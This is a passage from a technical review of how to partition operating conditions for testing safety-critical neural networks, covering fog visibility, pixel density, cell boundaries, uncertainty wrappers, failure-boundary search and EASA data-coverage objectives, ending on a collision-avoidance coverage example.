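Fauzan and Surya also tested the fog from ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark that degrades photographs at five levels of severity. This fog is a random haze that does not depend on distance. They placed it on their scale by finding the visibility at which physical fog would leave the same contrast. The median visibilities for severities 1 to 5 were 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 m, and the models performed well at all five severities.

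Accuracy varied by only 2.2 percentage points across the five severities, compared with 55.4 points across the physical levels. A developer could truthfully report that a model had passed the benchmark's most severe fog without having tested any fog in which it fails. A reader given only a severity from 1 to 5 could not notice this gap, whereas one given "55 m" can ask what happens at 20 m.

However, the conversion to metres is rough. Visibility at a single severity varied by a factor of six to eight across most of the images. The researchers also had to replace the matching method they had planned, because it implied that visibility was better at severity 5 than at severity 1.

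The main result is limited by its use of synthetic fog, which was perfectly even and lacked the blur that real fog can cause. The models had only 2 to 5 billion parameters, and two of them were given only some of the images. Their performance was not compared with people's. Nobody checked the scale of the estimated distances, and if everything was really twice as far away as estimated, all the visibilities would double.

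Even with accurate distances, "fails below about 14 m" would be a poor visibility limit for a car. The typical scene was about 14 m deep, so the models were failing when visibility roughly equalled the depth of the scene. By the formula, a pedestrian 40 m away would lose the same share of contrast at a visibility of about 35 to 46 m. That visibility would be higher if the objects in the boxes were nearer than the rest of the scene.

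Other networks can start to fail much earlier. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a drone detector suffered a third of its total performance loss at the lightest level of fog.

The visibility study does give a good reason to measure fog with a separate instrument. At 1.95 m, four of the five models did little or no better than chance, yet they gave their chosen answers an average probability of between 68% and 84%. A system that relied on such a model's confidence could keep operating in fog that a visibility sensor would have detected immediately.

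Measuring conditions in physical units also lets readers check how much of a category a test has covered. *GSRAIN* (2026) adds simulated rain of up to 13 mm/h to driving scenes, and its simulated car collided at 8.5 and 12 mm/h when another vehicle cut in. Both rates are near the bottom of BSI's "heavy" category, so tests described as covering heavy rain could leave most of that category untested.

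### Pixels on the object

Distance makes an object smaller in the image as well as fainter in fog. Pixel density, the number of pixels that cover one metre at the object's distance, measures the reduction in size. With a simple lens, doubling the distance halves the density.

*SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models whether anyone was visible in generated scenes with a single person at three distances. The simulated camera gave 187.5 pixels per metre at 5.4 m, 93.8 at 10.8 m and 43.8 at 23 m, so a person 1.7 m tall would be about 319, 159 and 74 pixels high. The researchers chose these densities to fall between the thresholds in a surveillance standard, which specifies how many pixels a human viewer needs to detect, observe, recognise or identify someone.

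| Model | 5.4 m | 10.8 m | 23 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x, a conventional detector | 74% | 65% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 78% | 70% |
| Average of seven mid-sized open models | 85% | 81% | 72% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B, one of the seven | 88% | 87% | 88% |

Most of the models became less accurate as the person appeared smaller in the image, but Gemma-3n-E4B barely changed. Distance would be an important variable for partitioning YOLO11x's operating conditions but apparently a poor one for Gemma's, at least within this range.

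Scores at different distances are not perfectly comparable. In night scenes, Yee and colleagues based the correct answer on whether a human viewer could make out the person, so the correct answer could be "no" even when someone was there. This probably happened more often at long range, which may explain why the smallest model improved from 10% to 23% as the person moved away. The scenes were also synthetic and never contained a crowd.

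A limit in pixels per metre keeps its meaning when developers change the camera, unlike a limit in metres. A lens with twice the focal length would give about 88 pixels per metre at 23 m, close to what the original lens gave at 10.8 m, so "up to 23 m" would no longer mean the same thing. The longer lens would not improve contrast in fog, though. A pedestrian 40 m away in 100 m visibility would cover twice as many pixels in each direction but still have only 21% of the original contrast, so a partition for fog needs both pixel density and contrast.

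### Where measurements fall short

The most common obstacle is missing measurements. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) notes that real-world datasets usually have no visibility labels, so it adds synthetic fog with visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 m to an existing driving dataset. This gives every image an exact visibility but, as with artificial frost, developers still have to show that real fog has the same effect.

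When a quantity was not measured, a related one can sometimes replace it. The real landing videos in Cappi and colleagues' dataset do not include the distance to the runway, so the researchers used the time remaining until landing. This works reasonably well because aircraft approach at similar speeds. Time would be a poor substitute for distance when cars approach a pedestrian, because a car two seconds away could be 10 m away in a car park or 60 m away on a motorway.

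A variable can also have a precise unit but be irrelevant to the network's task. Werner and colleagues describe a collision-avoidance system that operates between 10,000 and 66,000 feet. Its network issues climb or descend instructions based on the difference in altitude between two aircraft, not their absolute altitude. Test data could therefore cover every thousand-foot band in that range and contain hardly any cases of aircraft 200 feet apart. The researchers replaced absolute altitude with relative altitude in the network's ODD and added a column for the sensor that supplies each value.

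Two situations with the same reading can produce different images. In the robot-arm study, the researchers reset the lights to the level used for the training data, but the new images were warmer in colour and 47% more saturated than the training images, and those from one camera were less sharp. Dividing conditions by light-meter reading would have put both sets in the same cell.

*You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (Tan, 2026) provides some evidence against relying on simple image statistics, even though they measure what the network receives. Tan used Google Street View pictures of 435 places in five American cities, choosing places that had not been substantially redeveloped. A vision-language model scored each picture from 0 to 10 on twelve qualities, such as how safe, wealthy or green the street looked. Scores for the same place differed by an average of 0.80 points from one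 visit to the next, about two-thirds of the average difference between two places in the same city.

Tan then tried to explain these differences with six statistics: contrast, brightness, colour saturation, sharpness, the share of nearly saturated pixels, and a measure of haze. No statistic had a correlation above 0.19 with the change in any score. A model that combined all six with the dates of the pictures did best for greenery, where it explained 7.5% of the variance. For ten of the twelve qualities, it predicted less accurately than using the average.

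The statistics did respond to fog. In other street pictures, which people had labelled by weather, fog shifted the haze measure by 2.4 standard deviations and cut saturation to 38% of its clear-weather value. Windscreen reflections had no visible effect on the six averages because they cover only part of the picture. Whole-image statistics would therefore also fail to show that a reflection was hiding a pedestrian.

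Tan's result applies only partly to safety-critical detectors. About half of the variation came from the scoring itself, since reordering the questions or changing the image compression was enough to change a score. No weather statistic could have predicted that half. Detecting pedestrians is a much more definite task than judging whether a street looks lively, and a deterministic detector has no questions to reorder. The study also compared ordinary visits to the same place, without a controlled range of fog or darkness, so it does not contradict the steep fall in accuracy that Fauzan and Surya found.

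Two images with similar brightness and contrast may not be interchangeable for a network. Developers who want to use these statistics as cell boundaries should first show that their own network's failures vary with them, and should probably measure them around the object rather than across the whole image.

### What measurements do for a safety claim

The weighted sum relies on three assumptions, and measurements help most with the one about probabilities. If the developers measure visibility during the tests, and use instruments with the same definition of visibility to find how often each level occurs, they avoid the error that arose when labellers called light fog dense.

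Data on how often conditions occur is easiest to find for measurements of the environment. Weather services record visibility, but they don't record how often a pedestrian appears with 21% contrast and 40 pixels per metre. The quantities closest to the network's input tend to have the poorest records of how often they occur. For fog, developers can collect data on visibility and on distances to pedestrians in that visibility, then calculate the contrast. For effects without a good formula, such as raindrops on a lens, they would have to record images in service.

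Measurements give more limited support to the assumption that each cell's failure rate will hold in operation. They let developers make cells narrower without making the labels less consistent, but they control only the measured variables. Suppose a team tests a detector in 150 m visibility with pedestrians 20 m away, who keep 59% of their contrast. The car then goes into service on faster roads, where it must detect pedestrians 60 m away. The visibility sensor still reads 150 m, but those pedestrians keep only 21% of their contrast, so the failure rate from the tests no longer applies.

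Dividing conditions by measured quantities does little to support the assumption that the cells cover the whole domain. A visibility scale that starts at zero and has no upper limit includes every possible visibility, but a list of scales can still omit a variable. Using measured quantities may even make omissions more likely, because engineers may leave out things that have no obvious unit, such as street art that looks like a bus. Cappi and colleagues avoid this in their ODD by combining six ranges in degrees and nautical miles with plain statements that the runway must have its standard markings and that nothing may block the camera's view of it.

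## Deciding where cells begin and end

Whether developers describe conditions with labels or measurements, they have to decide where one cell ends and the next begins. For visibility, they could use one boundary at 200 m or ten boundaries 20 m apart. Ideally, they would keep dividing until the failure rate is uniform within every cell, as Wiesbrock's uniformity assumption requires. Wiesbrock states the assumption for his probabilistically extended ontologies (structured lists of conditions with a probability for each cell), but it applies to any partition. Most developers lack the resources to divide that far, but they can test one split at a time.

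### Splitting a cell to test it

To check a cell, developers divide it on a further variable and compare the failure rates of the parts. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) provide counts for such a comparison in *CUBICS*. They ran a standard detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K and counted how many of the people in the images it detected. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, calculated from their counts.

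| Conditions | People | Found | Detection rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 65–66% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 64–66% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 53–63% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 22.7% | 8–45% |

A single cell for all images would have a detection rate of 65.3% with a very narrow plausible range, but that rate describes fog badly, even though it describes clear days well. The rate on rainy nights is about 7 percentage points lower than on clear days, with a plausible range of 2 to 12 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Fog at dawn or dusk clearly needs its own cell, but a sample of 22 people is too small to show whether the detector finds 10% or 40% of people in those conditions.

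These ranges are calculated as if each person were an independent test, but people in the same image share its lighting and weather, so the true ranges are wider. Herd and colleagues assume a roughly constant failure rate within each of their cells, but they warn that failures may cluster in conditions the cells do not separate, such as dark clothing at night.

Finding no clear difference in failure rate between two halves of a cell is only weak evidence that the cell is uniform. If each half has 100 tests, with 8 failures in one and 12 in the other, the plausible difference runs from −4 to 12 percentage points, so the cell could be uniform or far from it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 8% and 12%, the developers would need about 880 tests in each half. Uniformity is harder to show for a better network, because detecting a difference between 0.8% and 1.2% would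 take about 9,700 tests in each half.

Very large test sets cause the opposite problem. With 500,000 tests in each half, even a difference between 5.0% and 5.1% is statistically significant. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) compared simulated aircraft encounters with the intended distribution. They found the usual chi-squared test unsuitable for so much data and measured the size of the difference instead.

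Developers who test for uniformity should also decide how large a difference matters. In the street-lighting example, the error equaled the difference between the two detection rates times the change in the mix. If two halves of a cell differ by 0.1 points, no change in their mix can shift the cell's rate by more than 0.1 points. If they could differ by 12 points, a 50-point change in the mix could cause an error of 6 points, and the developers should run more tests or keep the halves separate.

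### Setting boundaries before testing

The oldest method is to ask an expert. In his railway example, Wiesbrock sorts lengths of track and distances to signals into ranges with names such as "short" and "very short". He turns a cell into a concrete test by picking a value uniformly at random from its range. This is harmless if the failure rate is constant across the range. But if the failure rate varies and most signals in service stand near the far end of the "long" range, the tests will include too few distant signals.

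Cell boundaries drawn by experts may have little to do with where a network fails. Their main advantage is that nobody can adjust them to make the results look better if the experts set them before testing begins.

Equal widths are even simpler. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divides the altitude difference between two aircraft, from −1,500 to 1,500 feet, into 100 steps of 30 feet, and the last 60 seconds before the aircraft are closest into one-second steps. Anyone can reproduce these boundaries, but whether equal steps are sensible depends on the scale.

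For a pedestrian 40 m away in fog, the contrast formula gives 84% to 86% of the original contrast in a cell covering visibilities from 900 to 1,000 m, but 0% to 21% in a cell from 0 to 100 m. Placing the boundaries at visibilities of about 97, 171, 306 and 701 m would instead divide contrast into equal steps of 20 percentage points. The cells would then be narrower where the image changes faster with visibility, but the boundaries would need recalculating for pedestrians at other distances.

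Developers can also use finer cells where safety is more sensitive. Stefani and colleagues recommend choosing cell width from each variable's "criticality", which the developers must define in advance. Tests may miss dangerous regions inside cells that are too large, while cells that are too small create an unmanageable number of combinations. In their aircraft example, a large altitude difference can still turn into a conflict with a minute left, but only small differences matter in the last few seconds.

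Criticality describes where a failure would do harm, which may not be where the network fails. It is therefore a better guide to how much error a cell can tolerate than to where the failure rate changes. Stefani and colleagues also suggest checking merged variables, such as type and intensity of precipitation, by temporarily dividing the merged ranges more finely and looking for new safety-critical behaviour, much like the split test above.

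### Letting a decision tree choose

Developers can also use test results to place the boundaries. In 2019, Kläs and Sembach proposed the uncertainty wrapper, a separate model that uses the operating conditions to estimate how likely a network is to be wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) applies it to a pedestrian detector.

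Each simulated test produced a record of whether the detector was right, along with conditions such as rain, distance and how much of the pedestrian was hidden. An algorithm searched these conditions for the boundary that best separated correct results from incorrect ones, then repeated the search within each part. This produced a decision tree whose end points, or leaves, are the cells.

They then sorted a second set of tests into the leaves, counted the failures in each leaf, and calculated an upper limit on that leaf's failure rate with 99.99% confidence. The 1.2 million tests used to build the tree covered the weather settings evenly, to give the algorithm plenty of examples of rare weather. The second set, of roughly 400,000 tests, followed ten years of German weather records, to bring the mix of weather inside each leaf close to that in operation. They checked the results on a third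 set of about 400,000 tests.

The method produces readable cells based on where the network fails, but it needs a lot of data. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a network that recognises traffic signs, with at most eight successive splits and at least 200 samples in each leaf.

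At the study's confidence level of 99.9%, a leaf with 200 samples and no failures can only support an upper limit of about 3.4% on the failure rate. The study's lowest limit, which applied to 65.9% of cases, was 0.72%. A leaf with no failures needs about 960 samples to support that limit, and about 69,000 to support a limit of one failure in 10,000.

Those calculations assume independent samples. Groß and colleagues took their second set from 392 series of photographs, each taken as a car approached a sign, and repeated every series under 28 combinations of weather and other image defects. A sign that is unusually hard to recognise will cause related failures in many of those images.

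Trees also create abrupt boundaries. With a split at 15 m, the estimated failure rate may jump between 14.9 m and 15.1 m, although the images are almost identical. Gerber and colleagues tried five ways of smoothing the jumps. The best, which averages many trees, improved the overall error score slightly, from 0.122 to 0.119. But the part of the score caused by understating the failure rate rose from less than 0.000001 to 0.059, so the abrupt tree is the better choice for a safety claim.

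*Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones* (2026) suggests leaving a zone of uncertainty around each split, because the data may not determine exactly where the split belongs. In a safety argument, developers could apply the worse of the two neighbouring limits to cases in that zone.

The method can also be used beyond roads. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied it to flow cytometry, a laboratory technique for analysing biological samples.

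### Finding subgroups that fail

A decision tree divides the whole domain, whereas subgroup discovery looks for pockets where the network does much worse than average. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines such a pocket as a group whose average error exceeds the overall average by a set margin and whose members are similar enough for people to interpret. Without the similarity requirement, the search could return all the failures as one group.

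In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) search for weaknesses along variables that people have listed in advance. CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images with text, labels each image. An algorithm then checks single labels and pairs of labels for groups of images with high error rates, defined in most of their experiments as at least 1.5 times the average.

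In one test, a network should have recognised a person in each of 202,599 celebrity photographs. It was right 94.4% of the time but often failed on people in hats, probably because it classified the hat instead. The failure rate for women in hats was 69% using the dataset's own labels. It appeared to be only 38% using CLIP's labels, because CLIP had wrongly put many images in that group.

Suppose only 60% of the images labelled "hat" show one, and the network fails on 60% of those but on 5% of the others. The mislabelled images dilute the observed failure rate to 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 5% = 38%. Gannamaneni and colleagues reverse this calculation, using human checks of 60 images per label to estimate how often CLIP is right. Their corrected failure rate for women in hats was 61%.

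The correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the network's, which was not always true. For people in hats without beards, the corrected estimate was 69%, while the dataset's labels gave 51%. An overestimate is usually the safer error, but developers should check the labels again before using such a group as a cell.

Other methods, including DOMINO, Spotlight and SVM-FD, group images that a neural network represents in similar ways instead of starting from a list of conditions. In the same experiment, Spotlight's worst group contained 4,050 images with a failure rate of 92%, but the method gives no description of what the images have in common. DOMINO's worst group contained 64% of the network's failures, making it too broad to point to a particular cause.

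A group that nobody can describe cannot serve as a cell in the weighted sum, because nobody can find out how often it occurs. It can still help engineers spot a missing variable. If the group contained several pictures of street art, they could add street art to the list of variables. Gannamaneni and colleagues accept that their method can find weaknesses only along listed dimensions, so the two approaches are useful together.

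Fog and darkness vary by degree, so yes-or-no groups fit them poorly. *GH-ESD* (2025) instead looks for conditions where error rises consistently as the condition becomes stronger. Developers would still have to decide how much error is too much and put the boundary there.

### Searching for the pass/fail boundary

Developers with a minimum score in mind can search directly for the conditions where the network stops reaching it. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2019) did this for simulated driving, where most randomly chosen scenarios are uneventful. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, apply the idea to vehicle detectors with a method called ALONSO.

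The researchers started with 7,481 clear road images from the KITTI dataset and added five effects: fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground. Each effect had nine levels, from 0 to 1, and up to three could occur together, but they never combined rain with falling snow. This gave 4,201 settings. For each setting, they applied the effects to all the images and ran three detectors on the results.

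The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed vehicles and false detections:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of vehicles correctly detected, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of missed vehicles. To pass a setting, a detector had to reach 0.65 over all the images together.

| Detector | F1, clear | F1, fog at 0.5 and low light at 1 | Settings passed |
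|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 (72%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 (54%) |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 (12%) |

The percentages are shares of the test settings, not of real weather. YOLO11s did best in clear conditions and passed the most settings, but it was the only detector to fail in that combination of fog and darkness. At 2,626 of the 4,201 settings, at least one detector passed and at least one failed.

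Li and colleagues then tested whether one detector's boundary would work for another detector. They estimated each boundary from a limited number of tests and used it to predict passes and failures at new settings. The predictions were wrong 0.95% of the time with a detector's own boundary and 34.50% of the time with another detector's.

Shifting a shared boundary up or down to suit each detector reduced the errors to 12.32%. Using three times as many measurements reduced them to 5.22%. The detectors therefore differ in how they respond to combinations of weather conditions, as well as in how good they are overall.

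### How the search chooses its tests

Three effects with nine levels each make 729 settings, and testing one setting means running the detector on the whole image set. ALONSO runs fewer tests by using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that uses existing measurements to predict the score, and its uncertainty, at untested settings. The predictions rely on similar weather settings usually producing similar scores.

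In one example with only fog and low light, Li and colleagues measured YOLO11s at seven settings. For fog at 0.5 and low light at 0.875, the Gaussian process predicted an F1 of 0.658, with a standard deviation of 0.078. The prediction was about a tenth of a standard deviation above the required 0.65, so the chance of passing was 54%.

ALONSO measures doubt about a setting as p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. This is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. ALONSO next tests the setting expected to most reduce the total doubt across all untested settings. In this case, testing the chosen setting was expected to remove about 0.25 of doubt there and 1.28 elsewhere, because the result would also improve predictions for its neighbours. The setting scored 0.643, a fail, and ALONSO updated the Gaussian process's predictions before choosing the next test.

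The search stops when, three times in a row, no more than 10% of all settings are both untested and uncertain. A setting counts as uncertain if the 90% range of its predicted score includes 0.65. In 190 runs with three effects, the search stopped after testing an average of 69.3 of the 729 settings.

In 188 of those runs, the boundary misclassified at most 5% of the failing settings and at most 5% of the passing ones. In the other two, Faster R-CNN failed at only six and thirteen settings, and the search missed one of them each time. Most of the grid was easy to classify, so the stopping rule ended the search before it had fully mapped the small region of failure. Developers who use such a search to support a safety claim should add tests wherever a small region could be dangerous.

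### What edited images can support

Editing lets researchers change the weather while keeping every vehicle in place, which makes the comparison between detectors unusually fair. It does not reproduce every effect of real weather, which may also slow or thin traffic. Li and colleagues leave open whether the boundaries would hold in natural weather on a new route.

The fog in this experiment follows the usual formula, with a transmission of exp(−0.06sd) at fog level s and distance d. Under the 2% definition of visibility, the thickest fog has a visibility of about 65 m and the lightest about 520 m. A boundary from this experiment is therefore no evidence about fog with a visibility of 30 m. The distances were estimated from single images, so the visibilities in metres are approximate.

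The boundary also depends on the scene. In three consecutive frames from one drive, with fog and low light both at 0.25, YOLO11s found two, one and two of the four vehicles. The F1 went from 0.67 to 0.40 and back, so the detector passed, failed and passed again under the same conditions. When Li and colleagues predicted the boundary for individual frames from similar ones on the same drive, they got 77.76% of the pass/fail decisions right. Adding four tests on the frame itself raised this to 81.95%, but they still predicted a pass for about 16% of the settings where the detector failed.

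Dividing cells at a pass/fail boundary would also put easy and borderline conditions in the same "pass" cell. YOLO11s scored from 0.65 to at least 0.78 in the settings it passed. Li and colleagues chose 0.65 as the required score because it was the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three detectors reached in clear conditions, not because it was derived from a safety target. The search is most useful for finding the outer limit of an operating domain. Developers would then divide the inside separately, using a failure rate that matters for the task, such as the rate of missed vehicles.

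### Reusing a partition after retraining

A partition fitted to one network may not suit its successor. Li and colleagues' 34.50% comes from comparing three different detectors, not retrained versions of the same one. Two versions of one detector would probably disagree less, but retraining can still move a boundary. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes a search for starting positions at the edge of what a simulated driving model could handle. When the researchers retrained the model on examples from those positions, its success rate rose significantly on separate tracks.

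Improving a network in one region can also make an existing cell less uniform. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in both rain and fog, and its developers put the two in a single "bad weather" cell. They then add rainy images to the training data, and the miss rate falls to 2% in rain but stays at 10% in fog. The cell's miss rate now depends on the mix of rain and fog.

Developers can keep the old boundaries for comparing versions, provided they repeat the split tests on the new network. They should also keep recording variables that made no difference before, such as clothing or the type of precipitation, so they can split the old cells if a new version starts responding to one of them.

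### Keeping data back for the final estimate

Choosing boundaries from test results creates another problem, because some cells will look good or bad by chance. If the network's true failure rate is 5% in each of 100 cells, and each cell gets 200 tests, the ten cells with the fewest failures will show an average failure rate of about 2.5%. If the developers restrict the operating domain to those ten cells and report the failure rate from the same tests, they will claim about half the true rate.

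Searching for subgroups with unusual failure rates can flag some by chance. Nine yes-or-no variables give 162 subgroups defined by one or two conditions. Even if the failure rate were the same everywhere, testing each subgroup at the usual 5% significance level would flag about eight of them.

Kläs warned in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) that estimates based on development data may be overconfident on new data. The network's training images are even less suitable for choosing cells. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* notes that deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few remaining mistakes are a poor guide to performance on other data.

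Developers need one set of data to train the network, another to choose the cells and a third to estimate the failure rate in each cell. They should divide the data by recording, not by image. Otherwise, neighbouring frames from one drive could be split between the second and third sets, and the final estimate would partly repeat the results used to choose the cells. Gerber and colleagues kept each simulated driving sequence together for this reason.

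If experts fix the boundaries in advance, developers do not need the second set, which is an advantage when failures are rare and tests are expensive. They lose that advantage if they move a boundary after seeing the results. They also need new data for the final estimate if anyone redraws the cells because of results from the third set.

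## Checking that the test data cover the domain

After dividing the domain into cells, developers have to check which ones contain test data. This is easy with twelve cells, but a few finely divided variables can produce tens of millions. Some of the most detailed work on the problem comes from aviation, where EASA expects applicants to show that their data cover the whole domain.

### What EASA asks for

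EASA's concept paper on machine learning sets objectives for applicants and suggests ways of meeting them. Two of the objectives deal with coverage:

- DM-08 asks applicants to confirm that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate. The suggested evidence includes test data that cover the whole ODD, "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".
- LM-16 asks them to confirm that they have finished verifying the trained model. The suggested evidence includes performance results covering all pairs of ODD parameters. It also includes checks across the whole ODD that the model is stable, meaning that small disturbances such as sensor noise do not upset its output.

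Covering every combination of values in the operational design domain (ODD) can take far more work than covering every pair. Twelve variables with three values each give 531,441 full combinations but only 594 pairs of values.

EASA does not say what level of completeness is "necessary". It suggests dividing the space into hypercubes, which are cells with one dimension for each parameter, and counting the data points in each. The applicant decides how finely to divide each parameter. Werner and colleagues point out that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting such objectives.

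For ordinary software, aviation uses structural coverage, which measures how much of a program's code the tests have run. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains that such measures do not apply to neural networks. A typical image network performs the same sequence of calculations on every picture, so a single test could run all of its code.

### Where the rules stand

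The objectives are not yet binding. EASA published them in March 2024 in Issue 2 of its concept paper, which it describes as usable but not definitive. EASA can still apply them to a particular project, for example through a document called a certification review item. In June 2026 it released a proposed Issue 03, which adds further AI techniques and more advanced automation. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August.

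The formal rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that responds to the EU's AI Act with draft specifications for trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue a second proposal in 2026, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

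The industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) aimed for publication in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

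When it appears, the first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It will go no higher than development assurance level C, which excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

### What the MLEAP project recommends

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting its objectives. The results are in the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). The consortium, made up of Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, drew on more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. It then tried selected methods on small data sets, on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks:

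- transcribing air traffic controllers' speech
- finding damage such as dents and lightning strikes on aircraft
- avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft

The methods gave some useful results for images and tables of numbers, but not for speech. None could isolate the effect of even a few factors, so developers cannot tell from a poor result exactly what is wrong with their data. The consortium therefore recommends combining several methods and having experts interpret the results.

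It also recommends starting from both the ODD and the trained model. Before collecting data, developers use the ODD to specify what data they need. After training, they use the model's behaviour to find what is still missing. For instance, if a damage detector keeps overlooking shallow dents, they can collect more pictures of them, even if "dent depth" was not on their list of variables.

EASA's concept paper describes several of the methods MLEAP studied. One is principal component analysis, which compresses many variables into two or three so that developers can plot the data and look for gaps. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly. The plot can expose an obvious gap, but it can hide others because two points far apart in the full space may land in the same place on the plot. Evenly spread data are also unlikely to be representative.

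For images, EASA warns that checking only parameters such as altitude or brightness may be too shallow, because nobody can list every possible background. It suggests using a discriminator, a program that estimates how likely it is that a data set comes from the intended distribution. Developers check that the discriminator gives high probabilities to suitable data sets and low probabilities to unsuitable ones. They don't need to label the images, but they do need examples of unsuitable data, and the discriminator may miss kinds of unsuitable data that they didn't think of.

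ForMuLA, a 2023 report by EASA and Collins Aerospace on using formal methods, came closer to a simple count of cells. As Stefani and colleagues describe it, the report proposes dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each has enough examples. It does not specify how small the subspaces should be. In the case study, EASA and Collins Aerospace used only two variables, mission pattern and operating environment, and judged the result by looking at a plot.

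The size of the subspaces can completely change the coverage result. For example, any data set has 100% coverage if the whole ODD is a single subspace.

### Counting cells for a collision-avoidance system

Stefani and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), turned EASA's requirement into an explicit calculation. Their example is VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. They divided its five variables as follows:

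| Variable | Range | Cells | Cells kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possible values | 9 | 1 |

The full grid has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. Treating the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory as one cell each reduces this to 192,000.

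The researchers then removed cells that they considered impossible or harmless. One rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to come into conflict in the time left. The largest altitude difference that still matters is:

h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × τ)

Here τ is the time to closest approach in seconds, 100 feet is the vertical separation that counts as a near collision, and 53.3 feet per second is the own aircraft's maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet per minute. With 10 seconds left, h_max is 633 feet, so the rule removes a cell in which the intruder is 1,000 feet away vertically. When τ is about 26 seconds or more, the rule keeps the whole altitude range.

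The other rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, such as when the own aircraft is below the intruder and descending. Together the rules leave 76,416 of the 192,000 cells. The formula implies that the altitude limit removes about 20% of the cells. The rule about aircraft moving apart removes about half of the rest, so it accounts for most of the reduction.

The test data came from the researchers' earlier simulations and contained 1.97 million recorded states. These covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. After the two rules removed some cells, the data covered 2,001 of the remaining 76,416, or 2.62%. Coverage fell because the rules removed more than two-thirds of the cells that contained data.

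The data set was large enough. Drawing states independently and evenly from the 76,416 cells would take about 900,000 draws on average to reach every cell. But a simulated encounter produces a trail of similar states, many of which fall in the same few cells, and nobody had designed these simulations for coverage. A safety case that quotes only the number of test records could therefore be very misleading.

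The method also lists the missing cells, 74,415 in this case. The researchers propose turning these into new scenarios, running them and repeating the count until no cells are missing. The list is more useful than the percentage because it shows developers exactly what to test next.

### What the cuts leave out

Stefani and colleagues conclude that their method preserves all safety-relevant combinations. That conclusion depends on the cuts, and the largest cut is hard to justify for the domain as defined.

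Reducing the intruder's vertical rate to one cell makes the grid 32 times smaller. The justification for using one cell is that the intruder always flew level in the simulations, but the operational design domain includes intruders that climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. If a variable can be left out of the count because the tests never changed it, the count will not show that the tests missed part of the domain.

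This cut also undermines the two rules that follow. If both aircraft can change altitude, they can approach each other at up to 6,400 feet per minute, and h_max with 10 seconds left rises from 633 to 1,167 feet, so the intruder 1,000 feet away would be a possible threat. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the formula should use the sum of both aircraft's maximum rates when the intruder can manoeuvre.

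The rule about aircraft moving apart fails in the same way. Suppose the own aircraft is 500 feet below the intruder and descending at 500 feet per minute, which the rule classifies as harmless. If the intruder is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, the gap closes at 1,500 feet per minute and disappears in 20 seconds.

Even with a level intruder, this rule assumes that the own aircraft will keep moving in its current direction, which VerticalCAS is designed to change. If VerticalCAS wrongly told a descending aircraft to climb towards an intruder above, the mistake would occur in one of the removed cells. The altitude limit is more conservative because it allows for the own aircraft moving at its maximum rate in the dangerous direction.

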